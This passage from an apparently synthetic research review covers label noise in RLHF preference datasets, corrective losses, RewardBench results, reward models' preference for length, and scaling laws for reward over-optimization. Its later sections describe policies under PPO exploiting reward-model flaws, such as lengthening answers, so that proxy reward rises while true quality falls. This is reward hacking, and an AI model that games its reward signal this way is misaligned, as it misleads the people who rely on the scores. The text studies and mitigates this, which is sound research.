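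The three kinds of noise did about equal harm at equal flip rates. The kind of error may still matter, because none of the three consistently favours one type of answer, as a bias towards confident falsehoods would. The flat part of the curve may therefore be weak evidence about the effect of systematic errors.

Gao and colleagues also tested stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, as a remedy, but it didn't help. A larger KL penalty didn't undo the damage and sometimes made it worse. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly lowered the win rate.

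Confidence filtering, which drops pairs whose gold scores are too close for a confident choice, worked better. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, it removed more than half of the pairs and still improved the policy under stochastic and Gaussian noise, where close pairs contain most of the errors. It didn't help with random flips, which affect clear and close pairs alike. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made the results worse. The filter also took its confidence from the gold model, which real developers don't have.

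These experiments used DPO, not PPO. Gao and colleagues expect the results to carry over because the two methods optimise essentially the same objective, but they didn't test this. In PPO, label errors affect the policy only through a reward model, which can average some of them out or give high scores to answers that no labeller saw.

Dubois and colleagues built *AlpacaFarm*, which includes PPO, as a cheap simulator of human feedback in which language models replace labellers. Their pool of 13 simulated annotators used GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model with different prompts. To imitate human inconsistency, they replaced half of the pool's labels with coin tosses, which flips a quarter of all the labels.

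AlpacaFarm used noisy labels because clean ones gave unrealistic results. When models were trained on real human choices, their answers improved at first and then got worse from over-optimization. The noisy simulated labels reproduced this pattern, but the much more consistent labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not. Flipping some labels at random seemed enough to produce over-optimization, but the effect was strongest when the labels also came from all 13 simulated annotators.

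Random flips wouldn't reverse any preference in unlimited data, so they probably do harm because the dataset is finite. Dubois and colleagues collected labels on only 10,000 prompts. Flips shrink the true gaps between answers but not the sampling noise, so a reward model is more likely to overrate some answers by chance. PPO then trains the chat model to produce those answers.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting policies with the older OpenAI model.

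| Policy | Source of preference labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | None | 44% |
| PPO | 13 simulated annotators, with a quarter of labels flipped | 43% |
| PPO | Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| PPO | Crowd workers | 55% |

PPO on the noisy labels gained nothing over the SFT model, whereas PPO on the GPT-4 labels gained six points. The flipped labels can't explain all of the difference, since the two sets of labels also came from different annotators.

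The best policy came from human labels, even though they were far less consistent than GPT-4's. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a single judgement differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 10% for the GPT-4 prompt, 35% for the crowd workers and 43% for the noisy simulation. The human labels came from the same kind of people who judged the final policies, so any tastes the two groups shared, including a taste for length, would have favoured the policy trained on those labels.

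### An audit of HH-RLHF

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong labels in real data by searching the HH-RLHF test split for pairs whose labels clashed with those of similar pairs. For each pair, they retrieved 15 others with similar prompts and showed them one at a time to a language model as worked examples. They measured how much each example changed the probability the model gave the human label, and flagged the 450 most unusual of the 8,552 test pairs.

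Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most. It judged 191 labels wrong, including some on the similar pairs. In one case, a user who has been drinking says they are fine to drive. The chosen answer suggests trying to drive as a test, and the rejected one recommends a bus or an Uber.

The 191 labels are about 2% of the split, but the audit concentrated on suspicious pairs, so this isn't an estimate of the flip rate. Gemini also faulted 18.4% of randomly selected pairs, a rate that would mean nearly 1,600 wrong labels in the whole split. That rate is lower than the roughly 25% of training pairs that Wang and colleagues' ten reward models ranked against their labels on average. Removing the 191 labels raised the measured accuracy of one DPO-trained model only from 68.5% to 69.2%.

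Song and colleagues then gave the same flagged pairs to two more AI models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Together with Gemini, the three models gave the same verdict on just 48% of the pairs. At least two models marked each of 118 labels as wrong, including some that Gemini had not, and all three marked 38 of them as wrong.

The three arbitrators disagreed more than differences in strictness can explain, though Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to strictness. Gemini found a wrong label in 38.4% of the pairs, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. If they had differed only in strictness, the other two would also have faulted every pair that Claude faulted, and all three would have agreed on about 87% of the pairs. Random verdicts at the same three rates would have agreed on about 33%. The arbitrators agreed on 48%, which is closer to the rate expected by chance.

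The verdicts weren't arbitrary, though. Three other language models rejected the human label on 35% to 39% of the full test split, but on 73% to 83% of the errors that Gemini had confirmed and 87% to 95% of the 38 unanimous errors. Song and colleagues acknowledge that language models may agree because they share biases, and they collected no new human judgements that could rule this out.

### What makes a label wrong?

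When an AI model's label differs from a human's, which one counts as wrong depends on which the researcher trusts. GPT-4's labels differed from 41.4% of the human labels on Meta's helpfulness pairs, and Gao and colleagues list that figure as GPT-4's error rate. Song and colleagues instead treat such differences as evidence that the human label is wrong.

Differences in instructions can also make a label look wrong. Song and colleagues told their arbitrators to put harmlessness above helpfulness, but Bai and colleagues had collected helpfulness and harmlessness choices in separate tasks and let crowd workers interpret both words for themselves. A worker in the helpfulness task who chose the more useful answer to a risky question followed the instructions but could fail the audit. Similarly, *Safe RLHF* reports that workers agreed five to seven points less often when they had to weigh helpfulness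 and safety in a single choice, probably because they weighed the two differently rather than because they had become careless.

Even a careful labeller will often contradict the ranking when two answers have similar scores. Gao and colleagues controlled their stochastic noise with a temperature, and a temperature of 1 gives a labeller who chooses with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the gold scores. On the dialogue pairs, a temperature of 1.06 flipped 30% of the labels. A labeller who fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly would therefore give the "wrong" label on nearly 30% of these pairs, because the answers were so similar in score.

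When people disagree about which answer is better, their labels lower held-out accuracy but needn't damage the reward model. If people are evenly split between two answers, the correct score gap is zero, and evenly split labels train the model toward that gap. A reward model could learn everyone's preferences perfectly and still score only about 70% on a test set full of close pairs.

Collecting several labels per pair would help separate careless mistakes from real differences of opinion. If each annotator independently errs 25% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 16% of the time, but on an evenly divided question the majority is still equally likely to favor either answer. HH-RLHF usually records only one worker's choice for each pair, so its labels alone can't show how many of the disagreements are mistakes.

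## What did correcting or discounting wrong labels achieve?

Wang and colleagues looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF by training ten reward models on the same pairs, each in a different order. For each pair, they averaged the models' score gaps, meaning the score of the response labeled better minus the score of the other. A negative average means that the models, on average, scored the pair in the opposite order to its label.

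About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average gap, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The average gap was −5.86, which under the Bradley-Terry model gives the chosen answer a 0.3% chance of being preferred.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs to check whether negative gaps indicate wrong labels. They then sorted the pairs by average gap into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the original labels in the lowest group, 54.4% near zero and 95.6% in the highest group.

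Flipping every label in the group with the lowest gaps would raise agreement with GPT-4 from 16.4% to 83.6%. Flipping the labels of pairs with gaps near zero would lower agreement from 54.4% to 45.6%. Wang and colleagues held out a tenth of about 170,000 comparisons, so the 500 pairs in the lowest group are about 3% of the validation set. The strong evidence of wrong labels therefore covers far fewer pairs than the quarter with negative gaps, and flipping that whole quarter would probably make many correct labels wrong.

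Wang and colleagues also divided the training data into tenths by average gap and trained a separate reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths made them useful for training. This is weaker evidence of labelling mistakes than it seems, because the vote had selected those pairs for contradicting the rest of the data. A model trained on them alone would learn the opposite pattern even if the labels were a minority's sincere choices.

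### Flipping, smoothing and margins

Flipping swaps the chosen and rejected answers, so the new label is as absolute as the old one. Label smoothing instead leaves some doubt about which answer is better:

loss = −(1 − α) · log p − α · log(1 − p)

p is the probability that the reward model gives to the chosen answer. With the ordinary loss, where α is zero, a wider score gap always lowers the loss. With α at 0.1, the loss is lowest when p is 90%, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.20, and rises if the gap widens further. Smoothing therefore keeps the reward model from becoming nearly certain about any one label.

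The adaptive margin instead demands a wider gap where the ten models found a strong preference. The usual form, which Meta used for Llama 2, subtracts a margin m from the gap:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

For a score gap of 0.8, adding a margin of 0.5 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.55, the same as for a gap of 0.3 without a margin, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta based the margin on its annotators' ratings, whereas Wang and colleagues used the average gap from the ten models.

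The paper's printed formula puts the margin m outside the log-sigmoid, where it would have no effect on training because it would only add a number to each pair's loss that doesn't depend on the reward model's weights. This is probably a misprint, since the margin did change the results and the paper cites Llama 2 for the idea.

Moving m inside the sigmoid still leaves a discrepancy, though. For the pair about studying, m would be −5.86, and a reward model that scored both answers equally would have a loss of only 0.003. With the margin alone, training would then largely ignore the most suspicious labels. Yet the reward model trained with only a margin overfitted wrong labels much as the baseline did. The code may have set negative margins to zero, which could explain this result.

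Smoothing also helped on pairs whose labels were almost certainly right. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, the training loss quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose. They think the model was learning surface patterns. Smoothing slowed this overfitting and improved accuracy, and adding the margin raised accuracy further. On pairs with almost no preference, smoothing made little difference.

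### Better reward models and steadier PPO

Wang and colleagues then trained four reward models on the full dataset: one with suspicious labels flipped, one with the margin, one with both, and one with the margin plus smoothing on pairs with negative gaps. They compared these with an ordinary baseline on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where the two sets of labels agreed.

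The baseline and the margin-only model scored highest on the original labels, where their accuracy peaked at around 4,500 training steps and then declined. On the other two sets their accuracy fluctuated, while the three models with flipped or smoothed labels were more stable and did better overall. A developer who relied on held-out accuracy against the original HH-RLHF labels would have rejected those three models.

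This fits the concern that a reward model can raise its measured accuracy by learning labellers' mistakes. It could also mean that the correction favoured GPT-4's tastes over the crowd workers', although the reward models had no GPT-4 labels to copy, because GPT-4 relabelled only the validation pairs and the ten-model vote decided which training labels to change.

For the PPO test, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 2,000 iterations without a KL penalty, so that the penalty wouldn't hide differences between the reward models. With the baseline or margin-only reward model, the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model rose steeply and erratically late in training. With the three corrected reward models, it rose steadily, and the perplexity of the answers (how improbable the text is under a language model) was also more stable. However, steadier training doesn't necessarily produce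 better answers, and most developers would limit the drift with a KL penalty.

GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers to 100 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 100 provocative ones for harmlessness. All four modified reward models produced clearly better policies than the baseline on the provocative prompts, but helpfulness improved less. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because preference labels on harmful prompts are especially noisy. Label noise can't be the whole explanation, because the margin-only model also improved harmlessness without any flipped or smoothed labels.

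With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the smaller helpfulness gains could be chance. Another weakness is that GPT-4 both checked the labels and compared the policies. If it rates cautious answers higher, it could have marked crowd workers' labels as wrong for that reason and then rated the more cautious policy higher too. In the researchers' checks, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, close to the 93% agreement among the annotators, which makes a large bias less likely.

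Two sample answers show the change. When a homeless user said they wanted to live in a Walmart, the baseline policy replied that it was an AI and couldn't help. The policy trained with smoothing and the margin advised against it and suggested local organisations. When another user asked whether it was legal to put nails in a bat in Florida, the baseline declined to give legal advice. The smoothing-and-margin policy answered that making such a weapon was generally illegal, whereas the SFT model had said it was generally legal. The smoothing-and-margin policy's answer was more direct than the baseline's but not necessarily more accurate.

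### Losses that assume a flip rate

The vote requires ten extra reward models. A cheaper approach changes only the loss, using one estimate of the flip rate e for the whole dataset. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived such a loss for DPO and showed that the same formula works for reward models:

loss = [(1 − e) · L(label) − e · L(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e)

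L is the ordinary loss, A is its value on the right label, and B is its value on the wrong label. With probability 1 − e, a pair keeps its right label and contributes (1 − e)A − eB before the division. With probability e, it has the wrong label and contributes (1 − e)B − eA. In the average over both cases, the B terms cancel and leave (1 − 2e)A. Dividing by 1 − 2e gives A, the loss that clean labels would have given, which is why the corrected loss is called unbiased.

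Smoothing and the unbiased loss work in opposite directions. Reversing a label adds the score gap to the ordinary loss, so the two formulas simplify to

smoothing = L(label) + α · gap

unbiased loss = L(label) − [e / (1 − 2e)] · gap

Randomly flipping 25% of labels shrinks a 90% preference to 70%. Smoothing with α at 0.25 then shrinks it further, to 60%, while the unbiased loss restores it to 90%.

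This restoration has drawbacks even when the flip rate is known exactly. The unbiased loss pushes harder towards every label, including the wrong ones, so it works only if the right labels outnumber them. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 4 at a flip rate e of 25% and 25 at 40%. With limited data, a reward model that memorises individual pairs can also keep lowering the loss indefinitely by widening the score gaps within them.

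A wrong guess about the flip rate, e, makes the correction less accurate. Suppose the true flip rate is 25% and the true preference is 90%. Without correction, the reward model learns a preference of 70%. If the developer guesses a flip rate of 10%, it learns 75%, which is still an improvement. If the developer guesses 30%, the corrected preference is 100%, which would require an infinite score gap, so the gap keeps growing as training continues. In this example, overestimating the flip rate by five points does more damage than underestimating it by fifteen.

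Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, proposed a loss that limits the influence of suspicious labels:

loss = −log[(exp(gap) + a) / (exp(gap) + 1)], where a = e / (1 − e)

This loss is, apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the probability of seeing the recorded label when a share e of labels flip at random. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had rejected the equivalent loss for DPO as biased, because its average value under noise differs from the clean loss. But with enough data and the right e, its minimum is still at the true preference.

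The table compares the losses at a flip rate of 25%. A pair's push is how strongly it widens its own score gap during training.

| Loss | Push at a gap of 0.8 | Push at a gap of −5.86 | Learned value of a 90% preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.31 | 1.00 | 70% |
| Smoothing | 0.06 | 0.75 | 60% |
| Unbiased loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues | 0.81 | 1.50 | 90% |
| Bounded loss of Wang, Liu and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.01 | 90% |

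If the reward model ranks a pair strongly against its label, the label has almost no effect on training with the bounded loss. This helps when the label is wrong, but it can also keep training from correcting the model's confident mistakes.

Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm under their loss. The proof assumes that, without noise, one answer in every pair would always be preferred. Where people really disagree, an overestimate exaggerates their preferences. If the true flip rate is 25% and the developer guesses 40%, a 60% preference becomes 75% and a 90% preference becomes certain. The answers stay in the same order, but the exaggerated gaps can still affect PPO.

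### One PPO test with known noise

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the unbiased loss in PPO as well as DPO, on a much simpler task than chat. GPT-2 Large, an older language model, continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the reviews were served as the true reward. The researchers trained on 10,000 pairs, each with a clear winner, after flipping 40% of the labels.

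| Training labels and loss | True reward, PPO | True reward, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 40% flipped, smoothing | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 40% flipped, unbiased loss | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Under PPO, the unbiased loss recovered about three quarters of the reward lost to the flips, and smoothing recovered a little under half. The policy improved because the reward model did, which supports the idea that label noise can limit PPO. But the conditions were ideal for the correction, since the flips were random, the researchers knew their rate, and no pair was close.

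On HH-RLHF, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested only the DPO versions. The unbiased loss improved Llama 2 7B's win rate by 51.2% over the SFT model, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for smoothing. They had tried flip rates from 10% to 40%, and 10% gave the highest test accuracy. Annotator agreement implies a higher rate, 16% to 25%. The lower rate possibly did better because a high setting makes the loss unstable.

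### Removing pairs instead of flipping them

Later studies mostly tested corrections with DPO or best-of-N. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on four datasets to compare 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One method used the Fudan vote with eight reward models, then either removed the lowest-ranked pairs or flipped their labels. Another used a majority vote of six public reward models that ranked high on RewardBench. A separate reward model scored the trained policies.

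| Dataset | No cleaning | Fudan vote, pairs removed | Fudan vote, labels flipped | Six public models, pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 | 4.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 | 6.83 |

Flipping labels lowered the score on three datasets and left it almost unchanged on the fourth. Removing pairs raised the score on three, though only slightly on HelpSteer2. These results make the Fudan vote look better than it is, because Yeh and Li changed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data and reported the best outcome. Removing 20% of HH-RLHF lowered the score to 5.93.

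Yeh and Li looked at 50 HelpSteer2 pairs whose labels the six public models had rejected, and many had poor prompts. Some users had only greeted the model or asked a vague question, and others had asked for product descriptions without describing the products. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so flipping the label leaves a bad pair in the data. Flipping also made some correct labels wrong.

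Cleaning the data with the six public models gave the best scores on all four datasets, but those models also added information learned from other data. Few open groups in 2023 had reward models that good. Another reward model scored the final policies, so biases shared between the reward models could also have inflated the result. However, GPT-4o's comparisons on 200 prompts also suggest that cleaning helped. GPT-4o rated the policies trained on the cleaned data at least as good as those trained on the uncleaned data in 65% to 77% of cases. This measure counts ties in favour of cleaning, so equally good policies would score above 50%.

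When Yeh and Li removed the HH-RLHF pairs whose labels GPT-4o rejected, GPT-4o judged the new policy at least as good as the original in only 49% of cases. Using the same model to clean the data and judge the results therefore doesn't guarantee success, which makes GPT-4's double role in the Fudan report somewhat less worrying.

Cleaning may help partly because it leaves better prompts. One of the 13 methods ignored the preference labels and kept the 6,000 prompts that a tagging model gave the most tags, treating tag count as a sign of complexity. On HH-RLHF it scored 6.72, more than removing pairs with the Fudan vote did, so a gain from cleaning doesn't prove that wrong labels were the problem.

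Human relabelling can also target the suspicious pairs. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label every pair, trained a reward model on those labels and sorted the pairs by score gap. They looked for the point at the top of the resulting curve where the gap starts to change sharply. If that point is at +3, their method automatically flips labels with gaps below −3 and sends the pairs just above −3 to human annotators. It then trains a new reward model on the corrected labels and the AI labels that were probably right, and repeats the process.

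On HH-RLHF and TL;DR, correcting labels this way matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human labels. Xu and colleagues also report that DPO policies trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on fully human-labelled data. Because human labels also contain errors, matching their accuracy mainly makes labelling cheaper. The DPO result is better evidence that quality improved, but it didn't involve a PPO policy.

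### The same correction in a reward model and in DPO

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested corrected losses on reward models and DPO policies trained on the same data. They flipped an extra 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data and TL;DR. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, the total flip rates would be 25%, 35% and 45%. They tested the reward models by best-of-20 sampling, and GPT-5 compared all the answers with the SFT model's. These are the average win rates across both datasets and two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 1.7B.

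| Loss | Reward model, 0% / 20% / 40% added flips | DPO policy, 0% / 20% / 40% added flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% / 71.6% / 61.5% | 76.7% / 69.7% / 59.7% |
| Smoothing | 76.5% / 71.3% / 63.2% | 73.7% / 68.0% / 59.8% |
| Unbiased | 74.9% / 73.0% / 64.5% | 84.3% / 79.5% / 75.0% |
| Bounded | 78.3% / 76.0% / 70.0% | 86.3% / 85.0% / 76.8% |

With no extra labels flipped, the unbiased loss raised the DPO win rate by almost eight points but lowered the reward model's by one. The bounded loss raised the DPO win rate by about ten points and the reward model's by about two. A correction that works well in DPO may therefore do little for a reward model.

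The difference may come from how each method uses score gaps. Both corrected losses push towards wider gaps than the ordinary loss does on noisy labels. In DPO, a wider gap moves the policy further from the SFT model, which could raise the win rate even without better judgements about individual pairs. Wider gaps alone make no difference to best-of-20. They do affect PPO, so it may gain more from these losses than the best-of-20 results suggest, but Wang, Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

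The unbiased loss was also unreliable across models and studies. On UltraFeedback, it lowered the best-of-20 win rate from 68.9% to 63.6% for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 54.3% to 63.9% for Qwen3 8B. Wang, Liu and colleagues warn that a poorly set flip rate can make both the unbiased loss and smoothing worse than the ordinary loss. In Yeh and Li's tests without cleaning, DPO with the unbiased loss scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets, including 4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF.

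The bounded loss did better than the ordinary loss in every reward model test. It gained 8.5 points on average when the researchers added 40% random label flips, but only 2.3 on the labels as published. Random flips were therefore probably not the main weakness of these reward models. Systematic errors could still have been, because none of these losses can distinguish a widely shared mistake from a true preference.

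## How well did reward models judge answers unlike their training data?

Even with perfectly clean labels, a reward model learns only about the prompts and answers in its training pairs, and during PPO it has to score others. This distribution shift has three sources. The prompts can be new, as when a reward model trained on casual conversation has to score code. The answers can come from a different model, with its own style and typical mistakes. PPO also keeps changing the policy, so late in a run the answers may be unlike any that a labeller saw.

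A fixed test set can show how well a reward model judges new prompts and other models' answers. The shift in answers that PPO causes is harder to measure because researchers have to run the optimisation and track true quality during it.

### What RewardBench tested

The Allen Institute for AI released *RewardBench* in March 2024, when several popular preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and Nectar, had no test sets of their own. In most of its 2,985 pairs, the chosen answer is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug or a factual error in the rejected one. The team produced most pairs semi-automatically and then checked them by hand. They fall into four sections:

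- Chat (358 pairs) sets a strong model's answer against a weak one's, for example GPT-4 Turbo against the early open model Alpaca 7B.
- Chat Hard (456 pairs) has answers of similar quality, and trick pairs in which the rejected answer reads well but responds to a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740 pairs) mostly rewards refusing harmful requests, but 250 prompts only sound dangerous, and there the chosen answer complies.
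- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets working code against buggy code in six programming languages, and human solutions to maths problems against wrong ones from a model.

The overall score also includes older preference test sets, such as those of HH-RLHF, SHP and TL;DR, at half the weight of a section. The table shows the percent accuracy of five open models from the leaderboard's first months.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets |
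|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 98.0 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 86.3 | 71.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |

All five could tell a strong model's answer from a weak one's, but most did only a little better than chance on Chat Hard. UltraRM, from 2023, scored 58.6% there, about the same as Starling-RM-34B and RM-Mistral-7B. Starling-RM-7B, an earlier model from the Berkeley group behind Nectar, scored 45.8%, below chance. It was right on 80.0% of the ordinary comparisons in Chat Hard, but on only 31.3% of those where the rejected answer responded to a similar but different prompt. In those cases, it usually gave the higher score to the answer to the wrong prompt.

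UltraRM's safety results were even more uneven. It scored the refusal higher in only 18% of the pairs with a dangerous request, but it was right on 94.8% of the prompts that merely sounded dangerous. UltraRM was trained on helpfulness data, in which the preferred response usually answers the question, and it also favored answers to requests for which the benchmark counted a refusal as correct. Its low score on dangerous requests therefore isn't quite a failure to judge unfamiliar answers.

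The last row of the table is Tulu 2 DPO 70B, a chat model trained with DPO. RewardBench scored it by how much more likely it was to write an answer after that training than before. It did well on the four main sections but barely beat guessing on the older human preference data. A high RewardBench score therefore doesn't imply good agreement with human labels, nor does good agreement imply a high score.

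Some of the high scores may also come from surface features. In the maths pairs, the chosen answer is human-written and the rejected one isn't, so a reward model could do well by recognising human writing. The team guarded against the well-known shortcut of preferring longer answers by making the chosen answers about as long as the rejected ones or shorter.

### A preference for length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of PPO's success came from that shortcut. They trained reward models and 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on three datasets: the WebGPT comparisons; 100,000 pairs of StackExchange answers labelled by upvotes; and RLCD, a set of synthetic conversations in which one answer came from a prompt asking for an unhelpful reply.

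To separate length from everything else, they sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after PPO within each bucket. If PPO had improved the answers in other ways, the reward should have risen among answers of equal length. They also ran PPO with no reward model at all, using a score based only on length:

R = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 100-token answer scores 0.64, a 156-token answer scores 1, and a 230-token answer scores 0.53.

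| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT model, PPO with reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
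| Win rate over SFT model, PPO with length score | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from writing longer answers. Length accounted for less of the gain on StackExchange, partly because the SFT model's answers were already near the length limit, which left PPO little room to lengthen them.

PPO trained policies about as good with the length score as with the learned reward models. On RLCD, the reward model was 17 points more accurate than the rule of choosing the longer answer, yet the policy trained with it did no better. In these experiments, a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to the quality of the policy PPO trained with it.

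Language models judged the win rates, and they may favour long answers too. Singhal and colleagues checked this by sampling eight answers from the SFT model and keeping the longest. On WebGPT these answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons with ordinary SFT answers. The policy trained on the length score averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so length alone doesn't explain the judges' preferences. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to lengthen them by being more descriptive.

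They then tried to remove the shortcut. Changes to PPO, such as tripling the KL coefficient, shortened answers, but the policies mostly did worse than standard PPO and still wrote longer answers than the SFT model. Changing the preference data sometimes worked better. For StackExchange, they dropped pairs until the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter. The scores of a reward model trained on the remaining pairs no longer rose with length, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. The policy trained with this reward model still won 57% of comparisons with the standard PPO policy, and its answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257.

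Balancing the preference data by length lowered one reward model's held-out accuracy but produced a better policy, presumably because the lost accuracy had come from judging answers by length. The same balancing failed on WebGPT, where it left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD, where the correlation between reward and length stayed at 0.62 and the policy got worse.

The shortcut seems to begin in reward model training. For most training pairs, the score gap stayed close to zero across passes through the data, which suggests that the model learned little from them. The pairs with large gaps mostly followed the length rule, including those where the model was confidently wrong.

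### The over-optimization curve

A reward model's preference for length does limited harm while answers stay near the lengths in the training pairs, but PPO can push answers beyond that range. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as the policy moves away from its starting point.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, because collecting human judgements at every stage would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then ran PPO against each smaller model without a KL penalty and scored the policy's answers with the gold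 model.

As training went on, the smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For PPO, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where R is the improvement over the SFT model, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the SFT model, and log is the natural logarithm. The coefficient a governs the gain from moving away from the SFT model, and b how fast that gain shrinks with distance. The formula isn't reliable very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

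The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero:

a − b log d − b = 0

log d = a/b − 1

d = exp(a/b − 1)

At this distance the bracket in the original formula, a − b log d, equals b. The highest gold score is therefore

R_max = b · exp(a/b − 1)

Training against a reward model past the peak makes the policy worse, and this is the only precise sense in which the reward model sets a ceiling. If the policy drifts to e times the peak distance (about 2.7 times, or 7.4 times the KL divergence), the whole improvement is lost.

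The maximum improvement is sensitive to b. For illustration, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, the improvement peaks at 1.79, at a KL divergence of 20. Lowering b to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.09, at a KL divergence of 106. In this example, a reward model with a 25% lower b would allow a 73% larger improvement.

When Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the size of the reward model, a hardly changed and b fell steadily, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. With larger reward models, the peak was therefore higher, and the policy could move further from its starting point before reaching it.

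More data also gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization, but a and b changed less regularly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the field therefore had no explicit law for preference dataset size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed near chance and PPO brought little improvement. Training on the same pairs four times didn't help, but training on four times as many distinct pairs helped substantially.

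Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared reward models that had the same loss on held-out pairs. They expected these models to be equally robust, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. They found only weak evidence for this, and they tested it with best-of-1,000 sampling rather than PPO.

Inaccuracy alone doesn't make true quality peak and then fall. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality. Selecting for a higher score then raises true quality by 80% as much as the score, since 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so quality never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift, meaning that relationships that held in the training pairs, such as longer answers being better, stop holding for the answers the policy now produces.

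The ceiling depends on more than the reward model. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward models followed a different curve, d(a − bd), and peaked at a lower gold score than PPO. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and improved less, although both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It made the policy settle sooner but didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their PPO settings.

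The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judges. It has the same architecture as the reward models under test, and any mistake it shares with them counts as correct. The peak could come earlier if people judged the answers.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the same rise and fall under standard PPO with Meta's open OPT models, using a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found it in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The PPO formula fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the PPO formula, so the exact formula is less certain than the shape.

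### Ensembles under label noise

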